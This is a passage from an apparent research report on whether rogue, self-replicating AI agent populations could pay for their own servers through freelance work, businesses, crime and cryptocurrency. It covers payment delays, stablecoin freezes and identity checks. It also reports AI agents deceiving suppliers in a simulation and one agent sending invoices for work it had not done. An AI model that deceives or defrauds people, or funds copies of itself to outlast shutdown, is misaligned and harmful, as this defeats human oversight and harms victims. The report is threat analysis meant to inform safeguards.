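Working memory is a tighter limit. The 400,000 tokens that fit on eight H100s would give 50 instances active at once only 8,000 each, or about 6,000 words. An agent in the middle of a long job can easily need more than that for its instructions, notes and recent results, so the instances would have to take turns. If each were active a fifth of the time, about ten would be running at any moment, with room for 40,000 tokens each. This would work fairly well for agents that wake at intervals and spend much of their time waiting for replies. For agents that write code all day, 10 or 20 per server is more realistic. With 16 instances on a server, the rent is about $33 a day per instance.

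All the instances also depend on the same machine. When the host shuts it down, they all stop at once, unless they have copies of their files elsewhere and money for another server.

### Paying for a hosted model

Whether buying tokens from a company costs less than renting GPUs depends on how busy the rented server would be. PhalaCloud's test used requests of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, so a server running all day at the test's rate would process about 455 million input tokens and generate 57 million output tokens. Artificial Analysis lists an average hosted price of $0.90 per million tokens for GLM-5.3, the successor to the tested model. At that price, the same work would cost about $460, though the exact amount depends on the mix of input and output tokens.

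Renting a server therefore costs slightly more than using a hosted service if the server is always busy, and much more if it is often idle. If work came in only a fifth of the time, the hosted bill would fall to about $92 while the rent stayed at $526. Companies that sell access to models can keep their servers busy by combining requests from thousands of customers, which a small population of agents cannot do.

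The gap is even wider for the largest models. In July, most of the seven companies offering Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter charged $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written (Willison 2026). An agent that read eight million tokens and wrote one million would pay $39 a day, and it would take 53 such agents to match the rent on eight B300s. Heavy use of the leading closed models can cost more. The seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' business trial averaged about $133 a day each in inference charges.

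On cost alone, then, a small population would do better to buy tokens than to rent GPUs, although the seller could cut it off.

### Buying the hardware

Buying servers is a poor way to grow fast, though it makes sense for an owner who expects to use a machine for years. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives median asking prices of $324,438 for a new server with eight H100s, $246,000 for a refurbished one and $544,280 for a new server with eight B300s. Even without electricity and data centre space, the refurbished server costs as much as 468 days of rent at $526 a day. The same money would rent 15 servers for a month. If those servers earned a surplus, the population could expand again within weeks, whereas a single purchased server might take more than a year to repay its price.

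Cheaper machines can run large models slowly. Willison's 2025 post describes a trillion-parameter Kimi model running on two Apple desktop computers at about 15 tokens a second, which is enough for one agent working slowly but not for 50. Someone also has to receive any purchased machine, plug it in and keep it connected, so a population outside human control would have to find a person to do this.

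### Better models and higher rents

Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that AI token prices and GPU rental prices moved in opposite directions in 2026. The relevant measure for an agent that rents its own GPUs is how capable a model it can run for a given rent.

Renting hardware to run an agent became much better value in the year to April 2026, even though rents rose. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the best open-weight model a score of 54 in April 2026, compared with 22 for the best one a year earlier. Over roughly the same year, the midpoint of SemiAnalysis's price range for a one-year H100 contract rose 23%, from $1.95 to $2.40 an hour. Scores and dollars are not directly comparable, but the older model would probably have failed at many jobs that the newer one could finish.

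An existing population would also benefit without renting more hardware, because its agents could download a better model and run it on the same server, as long as it fits. The leading open model of April had a trillion parameters and could run on about eight H100s, while Kimi K3.1 Pro needs hardware that costs around four times as much per day. Smaller models are improving too, so an agent can become more capable without moving to the largest ones. Improvement may slow for a while, however. EconoTimes reported in late November that US limits on advanced computing could delay Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.5, until 2027.

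A rise in rent lowers the return ratio immediately. If rent is the only cost, a 30% increase reduces a return ratio of 2 to 1.54 and lengthens the doubling time from 30 days to 48, assuming a 30-day cycle and no shutdowns. At a return ratio of 1.14, a 14% increase removes the surplus. A better model raises the return ratio only if it brings in more money or does the same paid work on fewer GPUs. Competitors can download the same model, so much of the benefit may go to customers through lower prices.

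## How much money unsupervised agents can earn

An agent population has to bring in about $526 a day in spendable money to rent one eight-H100 server, and twice that to rent two. Tests of freelance work suggest that agents could come close to covering the rent if they never ran short of clients, but in trials with real customers, most agents have sold nothing.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that human professionals have already completed. The projects cover 23 kinds of work and come mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. They include architectural drawings, product designs, videos and data analysis. The median project cost $200 and took the freelancer 11.5 hours, while the means were $633 and 28.9 hours.

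An agent receives the client's instructions and files and produces its own version of the work. Three human evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

In the first round of tests, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Manus therefore tended to succeed on cheaper projects, worth about $290 on average. Evaluators judged 46% of all the agents' deliverables to be poor quality and 36% to be incomplete.

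Newer models do much better. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 still led the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, in July 2026. Some of the improvement comes from better test conditions. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their work. They could spend up to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 in the first tests. Stronger models have come out since, so the best rate today is probably higher.

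The automation rate measures the quality of an agent's work rather than its profit. If the projects Fable 5 completed were also worth $290 on average, it would earn about $46 per project attempted. To make a profit, it would have to spend less than that on average, which is under a third of its $150 limit per project. The Center for AI Safety does not report average spending.

An agent running its own model might do better. Renting a server that runs 16 instances costs about $530 a day, or $33 per instance. If each instance attempted one project a day at Fable 5's success rate, they would earn about $730 a day in total. At Opus 4.8's rate, they would earn about $385. Open-weight models are roughly four months behind closed ones, so this is a reasonable range for what instances of a good open model could earn in late 2026.

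Both figures assume 16 new commissions every day, at the prices human professionals charge, from clients who would reject more than four-fifths of the work. The test also leaves out the effort of finding clients and any jobs that involve talking to them.

However, the test makes agents attempt every project, while a real agent could choose its jobs. The first agents tested did best at audio editing, image generation, report writing and collecting data. Although errors can build up over a long task, the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates did not fall as the time a human needed for a job increased. An agent might therefore succeed at expensive jobs of the kinds it does well.

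An agent would also need to know when its work was good enough to send, and AI models are poor judges of that. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge as a possible replacement for the test's human evaluators. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while the humans accepted only 6.3%. If an agent sent only the work that a judge like this approved, clients would reject at least 65% of it. They would reject about 94% without the check, but even the lower rate would quickly ruin a freelancer's reputation.

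The newest models still struggle with ordinary office work too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Simulated businesses

Agents look much more capable when a simulation supplies the customers. Andon Labs, a company that studies AI-run businesses, built a test called *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds.

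The best model on the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra, finished with an average of $15,515. The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 finished with $8,314 and $8,164. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, about four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

These balances do not include the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs reports separately. Excluding its starting money, GLM-5.3 made about $21 per simulated day. That would not cover a $526 server, but one such business needs only a small part of the server's capacity. A model writes 60 to 100 million tokens over the simulated year, so a server generating 57 million tokens a day could produce enough text for more than 200 of these businesses at once, which would bring in over $4,000 a day.

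In practice, a population would have to find 200 vending machines in good locations and people to fill them. Computing power would not be the main obstacle, either here or in any online business where an agent mostly waits for orders.

Competition also reduces earnings in the simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares three models working alone with the same models running competing vending machines at one location. When competing, they finished with 22% less money in total than when working alone. All three also deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for example, kept goods it had not paid for. Real suppliers would probably stop dealing with such a customer, so some of the simulated profit might not last.

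### Businesses with real customers

In an Anthropic experiment often cited as an example of an AI making money, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop, losing money in the first phase and making a profit in the second. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* attributes the change mainly to better tools and procedures. Developers gave Claudius customer records and purchase prices, and made it research and calculate its own prices instead of guessing. A second agent sold personalised merchandise at margins above 40%.

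People did much of the work that made this possible. They designed the procedures, and Andon Labs bought a laser engraving machine that turned loss-making tungsten cubes into profitable ones. A margin on merchandise also excludes the cost of running the model that sells it. The experiment shows that agents can run a profitable shop with human help, but it provides little evidence of what they would earn alone.

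Other shops have done worse. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts how Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded an AI-run vending machine to give away its entire stock. It also links to a report by the news site SFGate on Andon Labs' AI-run shop in San Francisco, which had no customers during the visit and was losing money fast.

Three trials in 2026 gave agents real money and left them to work without help. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the first. An agent took over an iPhone app with 61 users and had 24 hours to expand the business. It improved the software but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It gained five users but earned no revenue. The bank balance fell by $99.50, and the total loss was $447.

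In Bottleneck Labs' second trial, seven agents earned nothing in 72 hours. Almost all of them spent most of that time asleep, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

The third trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, tested some of the strongest models available in December. Agents choose their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Every business had a bank account, card payments, web hosting and email. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds.

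| Trial | Length | Sales | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One existing app, July 2026 | 24 hours | None | $447 |
| Seven new businesses, September 2026 | 72 hours | None | About $3,200 |
| Fifteen new businesses, December 2026 | 77 hours | 12 | $2,742 |

Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales in the third trial, but its businesses lost an average of $203 each. Astra's businesses had the smallest average loss, $89, because Astra spent very little. A model can therefore rank first in such a trial by doing almost nothing, which would not help a population of agents grow.

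Three days is too short to judge a business, and the ban on unsolicited messages removed one obvious way to find customers. But the September agents had no such ban and sent 2,797 unwanted emails without making a sale. Current agents seem to have more trouble finding paying customers than doing the work.

Qu and colleagues cite a more successful case, in which an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly $29 a day and ten cents per post. They also mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run. An agent with that income and running cost would make a profit of about $5 a day. Fifty copies would have to share the same readers, so each would probably earn less.

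### The shrinking market for small jobs

Small, standard jobs are the easiest way for an unknown seller to start, but demand for them is falling because clients can now do many of them with a chatbot. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that project postings on Upwork fell in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025. Writing postings fell by 32% and translation postings by 20%. In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by a further 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

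Upwork had 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative production in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but average income per contract fell by 13%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. The two findings cover different groups of projects, but together they suggest that money is moving towards larger jobs that combine several skills, which are harder for a newcomer to win.

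SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study of 49,610 Upwork freelancers by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. Education, job history and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would be hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. This might make it easier for a rogue agent without a reputation to compete on price. But every other seller with an AI model can cut prices too, and low prices leave little surplus for growth.

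### Illegal income

A rogue population could also earn money from crime, and the largest criminal markets could in theory pay for many servers. The FBI's report for 2024 recorded $2.77 billion in losses to business email compromise, in which criminals trick companies into sending them payments. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, initially estimated that ransomware victims paid about $814 million that year to recover locked or stolen data. It also estimated that thieves took more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025.

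Together these come to about $7 billion a year, or $19 million a day. A population that took only a thousandth of that would have about $19,000 a day, enough to rent 36 servers. This is the basis of the argument that weak agents could support themselves through crime. They could fail at nearly every attempt and still cover their costs, because one success can bring in so much. The average loss per complaint in the FBI's figures is about $129,000, which would pay for one server for eight months.

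The averages are misleading because a few very large crimes account for much of the money. A single theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit made up about $1.5 billion of the 2025 total. Agents not capable enough to carry out large thefts would compete for a much smaller sum. Criminals also get to spend less than victims lose, since banks and exchanges can freeze or recover some of the money.

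The best direct comparison of value and cost comes from a benchmark that Anthropic published in December 2025. It tested whether agents could exploit smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. The tests ran on simulated copies of blockchains, so no real money was at risk. The first test used 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together exploited 207 of them, with a simulated value of $550 million. The value was up to $4.6 million for contracts that attackers exploited only after the models' training data ended.

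These totals come from contracts already known to contain valuable flaws. The researchers also tested 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws, at an average cost of $1.22 per run. Two models each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. The whole search cost $3,476 with one of the models, GPT-5. The return was therefore only 1.06 times the cost, even assuming an attacker could have spent all the money and had no other expenses.

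Better and cheaper models would raise that ratio for the same set of contracts. But the money in a flawed contract can be taken only once, and the contract's owners can use the same models to find the flaw first. A thousand copies of one agent searching the same contracts would mostly find the same flaws, so adding copies would raise costs much faster than income.

Agents have also turned to fraud without being told to. In Bottleneck Labs' September trial, one agent sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had not done. The researchers cancelled the invoices immediately, so it is unknown whether anyone would have paid. Outsiders also reacted quickly. Within three days, email providers had blocked that agent's messages and someone had publicly complained about another agent's spam.

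### Competition from stronger models

A rogue agent would have to compete for customers and computing power with companies, governments and criminal groups that have more money and often better models, so being able to do useful work would not be enough to earn much. A model that could have made a fortune when nobody else had a comparable one may earn almost nothing once its rivals have something better. Such competition would also explain why so few people make an easy living by leaving an AI agent to run, even though anyone can rent one.

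Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes that model as an AI engineer that anyone can hire for less than $6 an hour. A rogue agent that charged the same and worked around the clock would earn at most $144 a day. Sixteen agents on one server would earn about $2,300 a day, so they would need paid work 23% of the time to cover the rent. At half the price, which clients might expect for a weaker model from an unknown seller, they would need paid work 46% of the time. Agents that cannot find a single customer in three days fall far short of both levels.

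The usual reply is that models are rapidly becoming cheaper and better. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in less than a year. On Vending-Bench, Chinese models, many of them open-weight, trail Western ones by about 111 days, and they would catch up in October 2027 if Andon Labs' trend lines held. A population could also switch to a small model that runs on two H100s and pay a quarter of the rent.

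This is a strong argument against the view that open models will remain too weak or too expensive for agents to support themselves. It is a weaker answer to the competition argument, because everyone else gets the cheaper models too. If the cost of doing a job falls from $10 to $1, the price of that job is likely to fall too. A rogue agent gains a lasting advantage only if its costs fall faster than its rivals' or it finds work they do not want.

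An unsupervised agent may not need much of an advantage over its competitors to earn money. Many average freelancers and small firms survive alongside better ones because clients do not always look for the best provider. An agent also has no wages to pay and can accept a profit too small to interest a person. Competition makes fast growth from lawful work unlikely, but a small population of agents could still cover its costs.

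A rogue agent with an open model would face fewer rivals using the strongest models in criminal markets than in legal ones, because the companies that sell those models try to prevent criminal use. It would still face experienced criminals with the same open models, and defenders who could use the best closed ones. Its income would depend more on how capable it was relative to its victims' security than relative to other sellers.

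### How much of a market a population could take

We have no direct evidence of how large a share agents could take before others reacted, but the size of the markets gives some idea of the limits. Huxiu's figures for 2025 come from more than 2.2 million Upwork projects, or about 6,000 a day. A population of agents that won 1% of them at $200 each would earn about $12,000 a day, enough to rent 23 servers. Winning 10% would pay for about 230 servers, but the agents would be doing 600 jobs a day on one platform. Other freelancers would lose work, and clients would have many chances to compare complaints. Agents could earn more through other marketplaces and online businesses, but they would have to find customers for each one.

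A 1% share of the three criminal markets would cover rent on about 360 servers, and a 10% share would cover about 3,600, before any losses in moving the money. A 1% share spread over many small crimes might not stand out from existing crime. At 10%, the agents would be taking about $700 million a year, and police and security companies would have strong reasons to pursue them.

Responses to crime can shrink a whole market as well as remove one group. Ransomware payments fell by about 35% in 2024, and Chainalysis attributed the fall partly to police action and partly to more victims refusing to pay. Existing criminals might also respond to competition from agents by copying their successful methods or reaching the same victims first. An agent population's share of a criminal market would probably stop growing well before 10%, though this figure is a judgement.

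### Likely earnings per server

The table compares several levels of lawful income for an eight-H100 server with 16 working agents. The only cost included in the return ratios is rent, at $526 a day.

| Situation | Earnings per day | Return ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Results like those of the 2026 business trials | About $0 | About 0 |
| Freelance work at half the human price, with work half the time | $95 to $185 | 0.2 to 0.35 |
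| Freelance work at the full human price, with work all the time | $385 to $730 | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| As above, with twice Fable 5's success rate and prices 30% lower | About $1,000 | 1.9 |

Agents today would most realistically earn $0 to $200 a day. The $1,000 case would require agents to choose their jobs well and never run out of clients, and no trial has come close to that. Illegal income could be higher but would be much less regular. The smart-contract search would bring in about $560 a day if its return ratio also held on rented hardware. One large fraud could pay for hundreds of days of server time, while many other agents earned nothing.

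If agents became profitable, lawful freelance work would probably support tens to a few hundred servers before earnings per server fell to the rent. Crime might support hundreds, or at most a few thousand. Frequent shutdowns would lower these limits.

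## How payment systems slow or stop the money

An agent that earns $1,000 usually cannot spend it on a server the same day, because freelance platforms and payment companies hold a seller's money for days or weeks. Some also keep a large share of it. Cryptocurrency moves much faster, but paying with it limits where an agent can rent GPUs, and the companies that issue the most useful tokens can freeze them.

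### From the customer to the bank

Upwork bills hourly work in weeks that end on Sunday and releases the money ten days later. An agent would wait 16 days for Monday's earnings and 10 days for Sunday's. For fixed-price work, Upwork gives the client up to 14 days to review the result, then holds the payment for another five days in case of fraud. The seller must also wait three days before using a new withdrawal method, and the name on it must match the seller's verified name.

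On Fiverr, another freelance marketplace, the seller receives 80% of the price, according to Fiverr's *Your earnings page*. According to the money-transfer company Wise, sellers with UK accounts must wait 14 days after an order is complete before they can withdraw the money, or seven days if they are top-rated. A bank transfer then takes one to three business days in local currency and five to seven in dollars. Fiverr's *Withdrawing your earnings & managing payout methods* sets out two rules that would hinder a population of copies. Each account needs its own withdrawal method, and Fiverr may permanently close accounts that share one. After a permanent closure, the seller must wait 90 days to withdraw the remaining balance.

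An agent with its own website would need a company to process card payments. Stripe's *Receive payouts* gives a typical wait of 7 to 14 days for a new seller's first payout. Stripe will not waive this wait, which can be as long as 30 days in some countries. Later payouts are quicker. In an example from Stripe's *Payout schedules FAQ*, Stripe pays out card sales after three business days, and some banks take another two or three days to credit the money. PayPal may hold a new seller's money for up to 21 days, and Amazon normally holds it until seven days after delivery.

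Several of these waits are longest for new sellers. An established business goes through them once, but a population that kept opening accounts for new copies, or to replace closed ones, would face them repeatedly.

### The effect on growth

The most optimistic case for lawful freelance work, about $1,000 a day from a $526 server, gave a return ratio of 1.9. The table shows how different payment routes would change the doubling time. The table assumes that customers pay at the end of each 30-day rental and that nobody shuts down any servers. Only the Fiverr rows include a commission.

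| Payment route | Return ratio (ρ) | Cycle length (τ) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate payment | 1.9 | 30 days | 32 days |
| Card sales, established seller, 5-day wait | 1.9 | 35 days | 38 days |
| Upwork fixed-price work, 19-day wait | 1.9 | 49 days | 53 days |
| PayPal, new seller, 21-day wait | 1.9 | 51 days | 55 days |
| Fiverr, top-rated seller, 10-day wait | 1.52 | 40 days | 66 days |
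| Fiverr, ordinary seller, 17-day wait | 1.52 | 47 days | 78 days |

For an ordinary seller, Fiverr's commission slows growth about as much as its waiting period does. The commission alone would lengthen the doubling time from 32 days to 50, and the wait alone to 51. For a top-rated seller, whose wait is shorter, the commission matters more than the wait. At current models' success rates, return ratios were 0.7 to 1.4 before any fees. A 20% commission lowers that range to about 0.6 to 1.1, most of which is below break-even.

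Shutdowns make the difference between payment routes much larger. If servers last 100 days on average, and each has to survive only the 30 days in which it earns, the population doubles in 61 days when agents are paid immediately. It takes about nine months to double when they are paid as ordinary Fiverr sellers.

Payment delays also tie up money. To keep one server running through a 17-day delay, an agent needs about $8,900 from another source for rent, even though its customers have already paid enough to cover it. A new population would have to get this money before it could grow at all.

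### Card payments that customers reverse

A customer who pays by card can ask the bank that issued it to take the money back. Stripe's *How disputes work* gives the usual time limit as 120 days, and the payment company Adyen gives 540 days for some purchases, such as pre-orders. Stripe immediately takes the disputed amount and a fee from the seller's account, but a final decision can take two to three months.

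The time limit for customer complaints is 120 days, so an agent could have spent the money on servers well before the customer complained. If the account is then empty, the payment company may have to cover the loss, which gives it a good reason to hold back a new seller's first earnings.

Agents whose work often disappoints clients would also accumulate disputes quickly. According to Stripe's *An introduction to payment disputes*, sellers with too many disputes face restrictions and network fines of $50 to $150 per dispute. On a $200 job, losing a dispute and paying such a fine would cost $250 to $350, before Stripe's own fee. Card fraud is an even less reliable source of income. Card issuers send payment companies early warnings about suspicious payments, and about 40% of the flagged payments that the seller does not refund become formal disputes.

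### Wallets and stablecoins

Whoever has the secret key to a self-held cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it. An agent can create such a wallet without a bank, a name or anyone's permission, and Qu and colleagues point out that the payment network's rules give nobody a way to disable it. On newer networks a payment costs a fraction of a cent, according to Visa, and it usually arrives within seconds or minutes.

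Most cryptocurrencies change in value too much to be convenient for paying rent in dollars. Stablecoins avoid this problem because the company that issues them holds reserves to keep their value at, for example, one dollar. The largest, Tether's USDT, has more than $180 billion in circulation. Another company, Circle, issues USDC.

If both the customer and the GPU seller used stablecoins, the cycle would shrink back to about the length of the rental. But freelance platforms mostly pay into bank and payment accounts, so an agent that earned there and rented with cryptocurrency would have to convert the money, normally at an exchange that identifies its customers. A 2% conversion fee would barely slow a population with a return ratio of 1.9, but at a ratio of 1.14 it would lengthen the doubling time from 159 days to 188.

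Whether criminal income is delayed or blocked depends largely on how the victim pays. Stolen cryptocurrency and cryptocurrency ransoms go directly to the criminal's wallet, with no platform to hold them. Money from a deceived company usually arrives by bank transfer, so the criminal has to move it out of the account before the bank reacts and then convert it.

### Payment protocols for agents

x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for something as part of an ordinary web request. A program asks a website for data or computing, and the site replies with a price. The program sends the request again with a signed payment authorisation. A company called a facilitator checks it and submits the payment to a blockchain, the shared public ledger on which a cryptocurrency runs. No person has to approve the individual payment.

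Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, by contrast, lets a seller verify that a person authorised an agent's spending. Google announced it in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to Splunk's *The Agent Economy*. Qu and colleagues mention both protocols as ways for machines to pay without human involvement, but AP2 would be of little use to a rogue agent because no person has authorised its spending.

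The sums are still tiny. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, counted $52.7 million in x402 payments between May 2025 and September 2026. About half remained after Hodge removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers.

Even that half came mostly from ordinary scripts. A loose test for agents, based mainly on small and varied payments, matched 7.5% of that half, or about $1.9 million. A strict test, which also required months of activity and either a public registration or more than one seller, matched 0.6%. Hodge estimates that agents move $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which is less than the $15,800 cost of one eight-H100 server for 30 days. The tests may miss agents that buy the same service repeatedly, but even the loose test implies only enough money for about eight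 such servers.

Other counts use different filters and are also small. Visa and the data company Artemis found $15 million in x402 payments up to April 2026, after excluding tests and fake trades. In a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, filtering cut the volume for one 30-day period from a reported $24 million to $3 million on the ledger, and to $1.6 million without fake trades. Monthly volume also fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*.

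A population that paid for many servers through x402 would therefore stand out. It could instead pay by ordinary stablecoin transfer if the GPU seller accepted one.

### Compute sellers that take cryptocurrency

Some companies that sell access to models, including OpenRouter and AI/ML API, accept cryptocurrency. Account-based agents could pay this way, but an agent that runs its own model would have to find a GPU host that accepts cryptocurrency. The obvious candidates are open GPU marketplaces, where many separate owners rent out their machines.

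Akash is one of the best known. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, citing the research company Messari, reports that it averaged 58 active providers in the first quarter of 2026, with 334 GPUs available and 84 in use. Customers spent $253,250 that quarter, or about $2,800 a day, which is enough to rent five eight-H100 servers at ordinary prices. Later in the spring, AMBCrypto reported 217 available GPUs, which would make 27 eight-GPU servers if they were all suitable chips in the right places.

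Nanos, Nishball and Patel of SemiAnalysis tried to rent GPUs from the Akash marketplace for their review *Akash Network*. They could not get an H100 or an H200, and they gave up on getting a consumer GPU after waiting several hours. Akash is also recruiting people with gaming GPUs at home. A gaming GPU can run a compressed model with 27 billion parameters but not one with a trillion.

Akash has made payment easier to automate, although it involves an extra token. Since March 2026, the system has used a customer's payment to buy Akash's cryptocurrency, destroyed that cryptocurrency, and issued credit in dollars for the rental. Providers later exchange the credit for Akash's cryptocurrency at the current price. Also in March 2026, Akash launched a one-click service for starting agents such as OpenClaw.

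The sector as a whole is larger. Public ledgers show yearly revenue of about $80 million for computing networks with actively traded tokens, according to Blockworks Research's *Financializing the AI Supply Chain*. That is enough to rent roughly 420 eight-H100 servers all year. Revenue reflects only the capacity customers use, so there may be much more idle capacity. One network, io.net, claimed more than 300,000 GPUs in early 2026, but it is unclear how many of them customers could rent.

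In their research survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) expect small jobs such as inference to be cheaper on these networks than at ordinary cloud companies. Low prices would help a small population raise its return ratio. But after five or six doublings, a population that started with ten servers would use as much computing as all the sector's present customers combined, and it would probably push up prices before then.

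### Freezes and seizures

The issuer of a stablecoin can usually freeze tokens in any wallet, including a self-held one, by blacklisting its address. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, by the law firm EMM Legal, reports that Tether blacklisted 4,858 addresses in twelve months and froze more than $2.24 billion. Only 3.6% of blacklisted addresses have ever been removed from the list. Whale Alert's *Tether froze $4.2B in USDT over 3 years* (2026) reports that Tether has frozen about $4.2 billion in total, including $61 million in a recent case with the US Department of Justice.

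These are large sums, but a year's freezes total only about 1.2% of all USDT. They also average $461,000 per address, far more than the rent for one server. Many freezes are smaller, but a wallet that holds a few thousand dollars and has prompted no complaint is probably not a priority for freezing.

Freezes can be fast in urgent cases. Unchained reports that the T3 Financial Crime Unit, which Tether, the TRON blockchain network and TRM Labs set up in September 2024, has frozen more than $450 million. The unit says it has frozen money within 24 hours in several emergencies involving account takeovers and violent crimes. Ordinary cases probably take much longer because investigators first have to connect a wallet to a crime, but there appears to be no independent measure of the delay.

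Authorities can also freeze money in customer accounts at exchanges and banks. In Brazil's Operation Lusocoin, one of T3's largest cases, authorities froze assets worth more than 3 billion reais, according to ForkLog's *Tether, TRON, and TRM Labs Alliance Freezes $450 Million in Crypto Assets*. These included only 4.3 million USDT, so most of the value was in other assets.

Freezes threaten an agent's growth more than its survival. An agent that pays its server rent as it earns keeps little in its wallet, but it has to save to add another server. If it earns $1,000 a day and pays $526 a day in rent, saving another month's rent takes 33 days, and an issuer could freeze the savings at any point in that time. If copies pool their savings, a single freeze could lock all the money.

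Issuers would have to catch a large share of the money to stop a profitable population this way. At a return ratio of 1.9, the population keeps growing unless it loses 47% of its earnings. At 1.11, roughly the best current result after Fiverr's commission, a 10% loss is enough to stop growth.

### What public ledgers reveal

Public blockchains generally show the sending address, receiving address, amount and time of every payment, and anyone can read these records years later. If one agent sends starting money to a copy's wallet, the payment permanently links the two wallets. Investigators who identify one wallet can follow its money to others, and when some of it reaches an exchange or a GPU seller, they can ask that company for the customer's records.

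The ledger does not show who controls an address, or whether a person, a script or an agent made the payment. Hodge notes that agents can declare an owner in a public registry, but registration is voluntary, most agents have no declared owner and nobody verifies the claims. Controls designed for human customers also suit agents badly, because agents make payments that are too small to trigger most value limits but frequent enough to trigger most frequency limits. Server rent is easier to trace because agents pay it in large, regular amounts to a few sellers.

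### Whether a wallet is enough

In August 2026, Haseeb Qureshi, an investor in cryptocurrency companies, claimed that wallets and open GPU marketplaces already supply everything a self-replicating agent needs. An agent could receive money into its own wallet, rent a GPU without a bank, and start a copy that does the same. In a March interview, Bankless' *Haseeb Quereshi* (2026), he had argued that governments enforce laws by threatening people with punishment, but "You can't throw an AI agent in jail."

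Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet does not make an agent autonomous. They distinguish an agent's ability to decide for itself from its ability to keep running when someone tries to stop it, and a wallet provides neither. A wallet lets an agent make payments automatically, but agents can also do this through ordinary financial companies, and an administrator can still switch off the agent's server.

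This is a strong objection to the claim that a wallet protects an agent, but it does not rule out replication. If the owner of a machine shuts it down, the money stays in the wallet, and another copy with the key can use that money to rent a replacement. The population loses a server and perhaps some prepaid rent. On an open marketplace, each owner can remove only the agents on their own machines, and Allen and colleagues themselves ask how anyone could reliably shut down agents on infrastructure that no single party controls.

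Qureshi's point about punishment is also partly right. Allen and colleagues note that financial regulation applies mainly where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and that it is unclear whom the authorities could hold responsible if no person directs an agent's payments. But the authorities do not always need someone to hold responsible, because Tether can freeze a wallet, and a host can close a server, without knowing who or what controls it. x402 depends especially heavily on issuers, since 99.6% of the value that Hodge measured was in USDC.

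Qureshi's claim also leaves out income, which is its larger weakness. The businesses in the December 2026 trial could take card payments from the start and still sold very little. A wallet would not have brought them more customers. If agents become profitable, wallets could shorten the cycle by weeks, and the small supply of GPUs that can be bought with cryptocurrency would become the tighter limit.

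## Identity checks by compute sellers and payment firms

An agent can create a cryptocurrency wallet without giving a name, but banks and payment companies must verify their customers' identities. Most companies that rent out computers don't have to, although many rely on payment cards, which banks normally issue only to people they have identified. A rogue population would therefore probably face stricter checks when collecting its earnings than when renting servers.

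### What a full check involves

A bank asks a new customer for a name, address, date of birth and identification number, and checks them against documents such as a passport or against independent records. If the customer is a company, the bank also has to identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Rules often count anyone who holds at least 25% of the company as a beneficial owner. The bank continues to monitor payments after the account opens. If they do not fit what the customer said about their business, the bank can ask for more evidence, block the account or report the activity to the authorities.

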